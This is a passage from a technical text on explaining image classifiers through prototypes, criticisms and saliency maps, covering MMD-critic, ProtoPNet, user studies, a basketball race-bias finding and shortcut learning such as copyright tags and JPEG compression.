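With prototypes at 3 and 20, the largest values of $|f|$ are 0.17 at 0 and 6, so the two criticisms are the ends of the main group. But if 3 is the only prototype, the largest values are 0.39 at 2 and 4, next to the prototype, and the strays reach only 0.18. A single prototype puts all its weight on one spot, so the method treats that spot's neighbours as badly represented. It would pick 2 or 4 as the first criticism, and one of the strays only as the second, for diversity. Using $f$ without the absolute value avoids this problem when the criticisms are meant to accompany a single medoid. For the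 medoid at 4, the two criticisms are then 0 and one of the strays. Whether a point is a criticism also depends on the number of prototypes, since 20 is a natural criticism when there is one prototype but becomes a prototype itself when there are two.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to photographs of dog breeds, using embeddings from a trained image network. The criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly, included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The network may still classify these unusual pictures correctly, so its output for them has to be checked separately.

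The greedy search for prototypes is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible score, but only under severe conditions. According to *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Jitkrittum, 2017), a set of slides on the paper, the proof assumes that no two different examples have a similarity above roughly $1/n^3$ of the maximum. For the 645 postal sevens, that is about four billionths. A kernel that met this condition would treat all sevens as unrelated, and any two sets of the same size would have practically the same score. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the kernels people would want to use, though the search may still work well with them.

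### Later selection methods

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight that shows how much of the data it represents. With the kernel above, the weights for 3 and 20 are 0.51 and 0.18, or 74 and 26 per cent of the total, which is close to the true 7-to-2 split. A row of equally large pictures would not show the viewer these proportions.

To find the next prototype, ProtoDash computes each example's average similarity to the data, subtracts its weighted similarity to the prototypes so far, and takes the example with the largest difference. This difference is a weighted version of the witness function without the absolute value, so ProtoDash always picks the example that the current prototypes under-represent most. It can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another, for instance from the records of consenting patients to represent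 all patients.

Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) find prototypes and criticisms together in *MARGIN*. They link each example to its nearest neighbours and compute how much the MMD changes when they add that example to the data outside its neighbourhood. Criticisms are the examples whose values differ sharply from their neighbours' values. To test the method, they trained simple classifiers on criticisms alone. MARGIN's criticisms led to higher error rates than MMD-critic's, which they count as a success because criticisms should generalise badly. The test is doubtful, because mislabelled images would also lead to very high error rates, and the rare examples that Feldman and Zhang studied did help networks classify new images.

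MMD-critic is still in use. *TraNCE* (2025) uses it to choose pictures that illustrate the concepts an image network has learned, such as an eye or a mouth. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other objectives, including one that fixes the number of prototypes and minimises the errors of the nearest-prototype classifier. This suits building a classifier, but for explaining a network the labels should come from the network's output, so that minimising errors maximises fidelity.

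### How many examples to show

All these methods require the user to set a number, a radius or a threshold. In the slides for their 2016 talk, Kim and colleagues list rules for choosing the number of prototypes and criticisms as future work.

One common approach is to plot the objective against the number of examples and stop where the curve flattens. For the nine examples, k-medoids gives:

| Medoids | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
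|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 47 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The curve clearly flattens after two medoids. Curves for real classes often have no such bend, and in the class with ten strays among 1,010 examples, the curve gives no sign that the fourth medoid is the one that matters. ProtoDash can stop automatically when the next prototype would improve the objective by less than a threshold, which someone still has to choose.

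It is more useful to decide what the viewer must not miss. Someone new to a class may need only two or three pictures. For an audit, one can fix a radius within which two examples count as similar, add prototypes until they cover, say, 95 per cent of the class, and then look through the remainder or a random sample of it. In both cases, each picture should be labelled with the number of examples it represents. Bien and Tibshirani print above each prototype how many images it newly covers and how many of other classes it covers by mistake. Their first prototype, a "1", covers 986 ones and four images of other digits, so a viewer can see at once that it stands for nearly the whole class.

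The total number of prototypes also matters less than the number shown to a user. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) counts all the prototypes a network uses, but evaluates their quality on the five that respond most strongly to each image, because a user sees only a few at a time.

### Scoring a set of prototypes

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, a benchmark that automatically compares sets of prototypes by averaging nine measures, each from 0 to 1. It requires a network with prototypes in its embedding and a decoder to turn them back into inputs, though several of the measures would also work for medoids. One measure is fidelity, defined here as the share of examples for which the network gives the same output as for their prototype. Others include the average distance from an example to its nearest prototype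 and how stable the prototypes are when the network is retrained.

Two of the measures are directly relevant to choosing the number of prototypes. Compactness is $e^{-0.08(M-1)}$ for $M$ prototypes, which gives 0.79 for four and 0.49 for ten. Monke and colleagues chose the constant so that ten prototypes would get a middling score, so it reflects a judgment rather than a measurement of what people can take in. Input completeness measures how well the prototypes represent the whole data set. The benchmark divides each class into clusters and computes the share that are represented. A cluster counts as represented if some prototype is closer to the cluster's mean than the cluster's members are on average.

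This measure works poorly for very small clusters. In the nine-example class, the mean of the two strays is 21, and both are one unit from it. Neither is closer to the mean than average, so the pair counts as unrepresented even if both are prototypes.

Monke and colleagues tested two existing methods on recordings of heartbeats, with four prototypes and five trained networks for each. For one method, input completeness was 0 in four of the five networks, so the prototypes represented none of the clusters. Those four networks still had total scores between 0.56 and 0.61, partly because three had perfect fidelity. Monke and colleagues warn that a total can hide such weaknesses. Completeness is the more useful score to check first when missing subgroups are a concern.

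ProtoScore also barely measures how well prototypes cover rare cases. When Monke and colleagues added noise to 3 per cent of another data set and scored the original networks on it, fidelity fell by at most three percentage points and completeness fell for only one network. They take this as a sign that the benchmark works properly, since a few outliers should have a small effect. But it also means that a set of prototypes can ignore 3 per cent of the data and score almost as well, and none of the nine measures evaluates criticisms.

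### Whether criticisms help people

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic in a small pilot study. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture that belonged to one of them. Participants had to choose the right group as quickly and accurately as they could. The groups appeared in four versions: all the images (100 per species), prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, or random images, with equal numbers of images in the last three. Every participant saw all four versions, in an order that balanced out the effects of practice.

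| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |

The study had only four participants, all men. (The slides for the talk say three.) Each answered 21 questions, of which the first three were practice, leaving at most 72 answers, or about 18 per version. The advantage of adding criticisms to prototypes therefore amounts to about two answers. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 13 percentage points, as large as the advantage itself. The gap between prototypes with criticisms and random images is more than twice its standard error, which is somewhat better evidence that careful selection helps, but it still comes from very few people. Kim and colleagues called the result preliminary and planned a larger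 study.

The design also leaves open whether MMD-critic's way of choosing criticisms matters. One reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. Another objected that the paper did not compare the method with existing ways of finding outliers. The slides also list that comparison as future work.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran a much larger test of the same kind with online workers. The workers again had to assign a new picture to one of six classes, so guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. Each class had six images, either six prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. Stock and Cisse kept 1,600 answers after removing those that took less than 20 seconds or more than three minutes.

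They compared MMD-critic with two methods that use the network's output. The simpler one takes images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 as prototypes and those to which it gives a probability below 0.1 as criticisms. Their own method repeatedly changes an image's pixels slightly, each time to push the network towards an error. Images that the network still classifies correctly after ten steps are prototypes, and those it gets wrong after one step are criticisms. A prototype in this sense is far from the boundary of its class but not necessarily near the centre.

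| Selection method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Network's probability | 52.4% | 49.4% |

Six random images gave 49.8 per cent. Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helped, but in their table accuracy rose for one method and fell for the other two. These changes, between 2 and 3 points, are too small to mean much. With roughly 230 answers per version, the standard error is about 3.3 points for each percentage and about 4.6 for the difference between two. Even the best version is only 1.6 standard errors ahead of random images.

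Random images gave similar results in both studies (55 and 50 per cent), but MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms fell from 87.5 per cent in the pilot to 50.6. The two studies used different groups of pictures, which may explain part of the drop, but the simplest explanation is that the pilot's figure was largely luck. Both studies also kept the number of images fixed, so every criticism replaced a prototype. They don't show whether adding three criticisms to six prototypes would help, though people would probably use criticisms that way in practice. Neither study asked people to predict a network's mistakes, though criticisms seem better suited to that than to recognising a fox.

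### Black players as prototypes of basketball

Stock and Cisse also used their pixel-change method to look for bias in a network trained on ImageNet. They chose the class "basketball", whose photographs often contain people, and counted how many images showed at least one Black person and at least one white person:

| Images of "basketball" | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
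|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The training images were nearly balanced by race, but the prototypes and criticisms were heavily skewed. Stock and Cisse concluded that the network had learned a bias that makes pictures of Black people typical of basketball. No single medoid could have revealed this, because half the pictures in the class include a Black player and one more would be unremarkable. Seeing the bias requires comparing sets of prototypes and criticisms with the class as a whole.

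The strength of the evidence depends on how many pictures they inspected, and they say only that it was a reduced subset. The 78 per cent could be 39 images out of 50 or 7 out of 9. If the images were drawn at random from the training set, at least 39 out of 50 would show a Black person less than once in a thousand draws, but at least 7 out of 9 would do so about 12 per cent of the time. The low share among the criticisms supports the same conclusion, so chance is unlikely to explain both results together, even if the sets were small.

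If the difference is real, the network's "basketball" label is harder to change for pictures with Black people in them, but that doesn't show that skin colour is the reason. Pictures of Black players might, for example, come more often from professional games, with clear team shirts and a visible ball, and the network could be relying on those. When Stock and Cisse ranked the regions of one correctly classified picture by importance, the top regions showed the player's shirt as well as his skin.

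To test the explanation more directly, they collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network labelled every picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the other picture in each pair a different label. This is better evidence because much of the scene stays constant. But they chose the pairs themselves, showed only a handful, and did not report how many they had tried. The paired pictures also differ in lighting, pose and background, any of which can change a network's output. A convincing test would change only the skin colour in a large random sample of pictures and count how often the label changed.

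Stock and Cisse did not establish where the bias came from. They suggest that Black people may appear more often in "basketball" than in ImageNet's other classes. Skin colour would then help the network distinguish basketball from the other classes, even if "basketball" had equal numbers of Black and white players. The prototypes and criticisms of "basketball" are not enough to check this, because it requires counting people in the other classes too.

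## Networks that decide by comparing inputs with prototypes

If a network often disagrees with the nearest-medoid rule, one response is to build a network that decides by comparing inputs with prototypes. Fidelity is then perfect because the comparison produces the output. This does not guarantee that the network is as accurate as an ordinary one, or that a person can understand its comparisons.

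### A layer of prototypes

The network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* classifies the MNIST digits with 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the 784 pixels of an image into an embedding of 40 numbers.
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from this embedding to each of the 15 prototypes.
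3. For each digit, the last layer multiplies the 15 distances by 15 weights and adds up the results.
4. The digit with the highest total becomes the label.

If the weight between a prototype and a digit is strongly negative, being close to that prototype counts in favour of the digit. If each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the network picks the class of the nearest prototype.

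If training aimed only at accuracy, a prototype could end up in a part of the embedding space where no image lies, and a picture of it would mean nothing. Training therefore minimises a sum of four terms, $E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$. $E$ penalises wrong labels, and $R$ penalises differences between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. For $n$ images with embeddings $z_i$ and $m$ prototypes $p_j$, the other two are

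$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \|p_j - z_i\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \|z_i - p_j\|^2.$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype towards some training image, and $R_2$ pulls every training image towards some prototype. In the nine-example class, prototypes at 3 and 20 give an $R_1$ of 0, because the class has real examples at both points. Moving the prototype at 20 to 13, in the empty gap, raises $R_1$ to 24.5. $R_2$ is the quantity that k-means minimises, except that here training moves the embeddings as well as the prototypes.

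The network labelled 99.22 per cent of the test digits correctly, against 99.23 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. But $R_1$ only brings prototypes close to real images, so a viewer still needs the decoder to see them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when the training data are natural photographs. Three of them also worked on the digit network, and their new design, ProtoPNet, needs no decoder.

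### Matching parts of a photograph

ProtoPNet compares parts of images. Chen and colleagues trained it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species, which they had cropped to the bird.

1. Convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of embeddings, one for each of 49 patches.
2. Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total. The network computes the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each patch, and converts it into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite.
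3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the highest score decides the label.

A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. With weights of 1, the two matches would add 10.9 to the score for that species.

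In the first of three training stages, the network learns its embedding and prototypes together. The loss penalizes wrong labels, images with no patch near any prototype of their own class, and images with patches near prototypes of other classes. Choosing a class medoid involves no penalty like the last one.

The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training image of its class:

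$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|,$$

where $Z_j$ contains the embeddings of all those patches. After this step, every prototype has a photograph it came from. The swap could change the network's predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correctly classified image keeps its label if, among other conditions, the prototypes move only a little and the top two scores are far enough apart.

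The last stage adjusts the weights of the sum, pushing those between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero. This way, the network rarely treats a bird's lack of resemblance to a woodpecker as evidence that it is a sparrow.

### Adding prototypes to a network that is already trained

ProtoPNet requires retraining. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) introduces KMEx, which keeps the encoder of an existing network and replaces only the classifier. KMEx runs k-means on the embeddings of each class, usually with five clusters, and uses the cluster means as prototypes. A new input gets the class of the nearest prototype. This is very close to the nearest-medoid rule, except that it uses several means per class instead of one medoid, and the rule is itself the classifier.

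KMEx shows each prototype as the training image nearest to the cluster mean. This image is normally the cluster's medoid under squared distance. The calculation still uses the mean, which can lie far from the image in KMEx's 512-dimensional space.

Angelov and Soares (2019), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, also start from a trained network, which they use to turn each image into 4,096 numbers. Their method, xDNN, then goes through the images of a class one at a time and gives each a density, which is higher the closer the image is to the class mean. An image becomes a new prototype if its density is at least as high as that of every existing prototype, or at least as low. Otherwise it joins the nearest prototype. A new input gets the class of the prototype most similar to it.

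Angelov and Soares describe xDNN's prototypes as real images at peaks of density, but the rule for low densities also turns some outliers into prototypes. These may be useful to a viewer who would otherwise see only central cases. When an image joins a prototype, xDNN shifts the prototype's stored numbers towards that image without changing the picture, so the real image shown to the viewer may no longer match the numbers used in the comparison.

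### The cost in accuracy

| Method | Data | With prototypes | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype layer with decoder | Digits (MNIST) | 99.22% | 99.23% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Birds | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet, DenseNet-121 | Birds | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | Birds | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-152 | Birds | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| KMEx, ResNet-34 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85.3% | 85.6% |
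| xDNN, VGG-16 | Road scenes (iRoads) | 99.59% | 99.51% |

None of these losses is large. ProtoPNet's loss depends on its base network, and with VGG-19 it gained nearly three points. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8 per cent by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets, but that combined system has 6,000 prototypes to inspect. The difference for xDNN is less than one image in a test set of about 930.

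KMEx's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's on all seven data sets in its evaluation. This shows that KMEx is a good replacement for the network, but not that it explains the network, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with the two disagreeing on anything from 0.3 to 29 per cent of the images. Such disagreement doesn't matter if KMEx replaces the network, but anyone who keeps the network and uses KMEx's prototypes to explain it needs to measure fidelity, as with medoids.

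### How far the explanation is faithful by design

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* describes its explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes", and Chen and colleagues make the same claim for ProtoPNet. They are right about the last step. Anyone can multiply the woodpecker's similarities by the weights and check the total, whereas a medoid allows no such check of an ordinary network.

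The similarities come from the convolutional layers, which are as hard to understand as in any other network, so nobody can see directly why the head scored 6.499. An ordinary network also ends in a weighted sum, and *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* shows that its last layer can count as a set of prototypes. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, accordingly says that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. ProtoPNet's advantage is that each term of its sum comes with a picture, but this helps only if the viewer can tell from the picture what the number measures.

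Even the list of prototypes can mislead, because some prototypes are never the nearest one to any training image. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* reports that in a version of ProtoPNet that compares whole images, the share of such prototypes ranged from 16 per cent on sketches to 70 per cent on photographs of faces. They may still add a little to the scores, but a viewer will take them for important variants of the class. KMEx had none, since each of its prototypes is the mean of a group of real images.

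### Similar to the network but not to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that for ProtoPNet's explanations to work, the network must treat two patches as similar exactly when a person does. They designed two experiments, one to challenge each direction of this claim.

In the first, they took a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that it matched to a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. In their examples, the network still named the right species, but its explanation now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with high similarity.

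Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five strongest matches. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved, which is a lenient standard. The attack succeeded on 99.5 per cent of photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, and on 93 per cent for one built on ResNet-34. Such noise would not appear in bird photographs by accident, and ordinary networks are also vulnerable to tiny deliberate changes. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the result is not very surprising, but it does show that part of a photograph can closely match a prototype of a head without showing a head.

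Their second experiment is more worrying because it could happen in practice. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved those photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as if they had come from a different source. A person hardly sees the difference. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture, then tested them once with the same species compressed and once with no compression:

| Network | Same species compressed | No compression |
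|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the species whose photographs lacked the compression. If these make up about half the photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy on them fell by roughly 71 percentage points, perhaps from 80 per cent to around 10. The network had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species, but its explanations showed only matching heads and wings. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from a photograph, its similarity to the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply, and different prototypes often became the best matches.

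This is the same kind of shortcut as image width in the retinopathy photographs, and building the prototypes into the network did not reveal it. Although the weighted sum was correct, a viewer would still have misunderstood why the network predicted the species.

### Whether the highlighted patch is the right one

ProtoPNet also draws a box on the photograph to show where it found each prototype. It enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values. But Le and colleagues warn that a match may depend on pixels outside the box, because the convolutional layers mix information from a much wider area into each cell.

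In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) examined which parts of an image best matched each prototype. One prototype of the rusty blackbird showed its neck, but in other photographs of the species the best match was sometimes the eyes or the beak. In a network trained on everyday objects, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. When the researchers cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes came from other species.

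They also made a simple data set of rendered shapes. Every image in one class, for example, contained a cube, a sphere and a cone. All of ProtoPNet's prototypes for one of the three classes showed background, yet the network was highly accurate. It may have recognised that class by eliminating the other two, or the background patches may have carried information about the shapes next to them, but the boxes don't show which.

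Instead of using the enlarged grid, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) traces a similarity back through the layers to individual pixels. For the red-breasted merganser, the box showed the back of the bird's head, while PRP highlighted the beak. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found PRP's maps more precise but not reliably easier to interpret.

Hiding pixels gives a more objective test. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* reports an experiment that gradually replaced pixels with noise, starting with those PRP rated least relevant, and averaged the network's confidence in its original label over the whole process. If the map is right, confidence should stay high until the noise reaches the important pixels. On MNIST, ProtoPNet scored 0.57, against 0.40 for an ordinary network with a comparable saliency map, but on the photographs of STL-10 it scored 0.45 against 0.47.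 Part of any difference may reflect how well each network copes with noise, so these figures are weak evidence that prototypes make explanations more accurate about which pixels matter.

### The designers' case and later repairs

Chen and colleagues, who designed ProtoPNet, had already looked at similar evidence by searching the bird photographs for the patches nearest to each prototype. They report that these patches generally show the same part, such as the yellow stripe on a golden-winged warbler's wing. Where the nearest patches came from several species, the prototype usually showed background, and their software can remove such prototypes automatically. This addresses the complaint about background prototypes fairly well, but not the compression experiment, since the nearest patches could all show the same stripe and also share the same compression. Hoffmann and colleagues say that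 they don't dispute the general usefulness of prototypes and mean their paper as a call for caution.

They also tried two repairs. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of the head-to-stomach attack on ResNet-18 from 99.5 to 34 per cent, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent, which few users would accept. Compressing random training photographs of every species removed the link between compression and species, made the similarities steadier, and gave 76.3 per cent accuracy on uncompressed photographs. But somebody has to suspect the shortcut before they can remove it this way.

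Other repairs use human knowledge. Alina Barnett, one of ProtoPNet's designers, and colleagues built IAIA-BL for mammograms. Its training uses doctors' outlines of the areas that matter and penalizes prototypes that respond to healthy tissue. In PIP-Net, another successor to ProtoPNet, a person can inspect the prototypes and set the weight of a suspicious one to zero, for instance if it shows a text marker on an X-ray. This is certain to remove that prototype's contribution because the network decides by summing the weighted prototype scores, whereas deleting a medoid from an explanation would not change the network.

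A more recent line of work returns to explaining ordinary networks. *ProDG*, by Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), rotates the embedding $h$ with a matrix $U$ so that each coordinate responds, as far as possible, to a single visual feature. It then rotates the weights $W$ of the last layer to match. Since $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix,

$$(W U^\top)(U h) = W h,$$

and every score stays exactly the same. There is no loss of accuracy and no doubt about fidelity to the labels. To illustrate a coordinate, an image generator produces pictures that activate it strongly, so the method needs no training images and exposes no patient's record. The weak point is again the picture. A generated tortoise shell can activate a coordinate strongly without showing what activated it in the user's own image.

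### What researchers have tested in medical imaging

Le and colleagues give the most complete view of current practice. Their survey includes 486 studies up to 7 November 2026, of which they analysed 101 in detail, chosen largely for new methods. Only 26 of the 101 explain their output by showing whole cases or parts of images. The survey recommends testing such explanations at five levels, each with its own question:

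1. If the model also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change without the prototypes?
2. Does a prototype's similarity fall when somebody removes the highlighted region?
3. Does the prediction change when somebody removes the prototype?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanations than with the predictions alone?

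Passing the test at one level doesn't imply passing at another. In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, a prototype could pass at the second and third levels even though its similarity was due to compression. Of the 26 studies, only four tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model, one at the second level and three at the third. Most of the others showed a few hand-picked images, measured overlap with expert-marked lesions, or scored the prototypes themselves.

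Only two of the studies tested the explanations with people, and one of these had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. The survey's detailed sample leaves out routine applications of existing methods, so the remaining studies may include more user tests. But the sampled studies have the most original designs, and one would hope to find such tests there.

The other study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model divides the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 intervals, and neighbouring intervals share prototypes. Nicolson and colleagues removed small weights so that the four prototypes on display accounted for about 80 per cent of the model's reasoning on average, which makes this a favourable case for the method.

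Ten sonographers estimated the age first on their own, then with the model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and the prototypes. The prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the prototypes did not significantly reduce it further, and some sonographers did worse with them. The prototypes made the group more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted the model or relied on it.

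With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Participants also always saw the prototypes last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. But a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy is a poor outcome for a medical tool, and testing the model alone could not have revealed it.

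## What saliency maps and prototypes each show

A prototype gives the viewer a known case to compare with the input, but it does not show which parts of the input the classifier used. A saliency map is the usual tool for that.

### How to make a saliency map

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps are detailed but noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the last convolutional layer, where features combine many pixels but still correspond to locations in the image.

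That layer produces a set of feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers showing how strongly one feature responds at each position. For feature map $A^k$ and the score $y^c$ of class $c$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of the grid to get a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

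$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each a 2-by-2 grid, one responding to manes and the other to wheels. The gradients of the "horse" score with respect to the mane map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so the map's weight is their average, 0.5. For the wheel map they are −0.2, −0.4, −0.2 and 0, so its weight is −0.2.

| Position | Mane map | Wheel map | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
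|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The result is brightest at the top left, where the mane is. The wheels on the right count against "horse", but after ReLU they look the same as a patch with no effect.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 positions, and they enlarged the resulting map to the size of the photograph. A map this coarse can locate a cat but not its stripes. But the map does depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat and the map for "boxer" highlighted the dog.

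Masking methods cover part of the input, run the network again and record how far the score falls. If covering the mane lowers the "horse" score from 8 to 3, that patch gets a value of 5. Masking needs no access to the network's internals, and it measures the effect of an actual change to the input. But covering each patch of a 14-by-14 grid takes 196 extra runs, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In the cat-and-dog example, the two approaches gave very similar maps.

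Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If a photograph shows two horses, covering either one may hardly change the score, even though the network relies on both. Some methods therefore cover many patches at once, either at random or in a systematic search for the most important set. According to *PhaseWin* (2026), thorough searches require a lot of computation, and searches that require less are somewhat less faithful to the network.

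### Location and resemblance

A bright patch over a horse's head in a saliency map shows where the evidence lies, but not whether the network responded to the shape of the ears, the colour of the coat or something else there. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines maps with named concepts such as "yellow beak" for this reason. A medoid shows a whole horse, but not where the resemblance lies.

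The right map also depends on the question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that researchers do not agree on what saliency maps are for. "Why a husky?" and "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" can have different answers, because fur that distinguishes two breeds may be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Most saliency methods, and most tests of them, address only the first kind of question. A medoid comparison that includes the runner-up class already addresses the second. Grad-CAM can do so too, because its formula works for any differentiable output, so the score $y^c$ can be replaced with the difference between two classes' scores.

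### Horses recognised by a photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known shortcut that a saliency map has exposed. The researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs containing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically and separates the classes with a linear rule. They were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

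To make the maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the class score and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The values $R_p$ of the pixels then add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The network's maps highlighted horses and riders. For some photographs, the older classifier's maps were brightest on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the data set as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

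A heatmap only suggests a shortcut, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested for one by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output, so only the older classifier relied on the shortcut.

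Finding a shortcut this way depends on somebody looking at the right heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which searches the heatmaps of a whole class:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the linked heatmaps into clusters.
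4. Estimate the number of well-separated clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each eigenvalue of exactly zero corresponds to a completely separate cluster, and a few values near zero followed by a jump suggest clusters that are almost separate.

A person then inspects the clusters. The older classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright photograph, a tag in a wide photograph, and hurdles or other surroundings of a riding competition. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not separate the tagged ones, probably because the tag covers few pixels. Clustering the neural network's heatmaps did not separate them either, as one would expect if the network ignored the tag.

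SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

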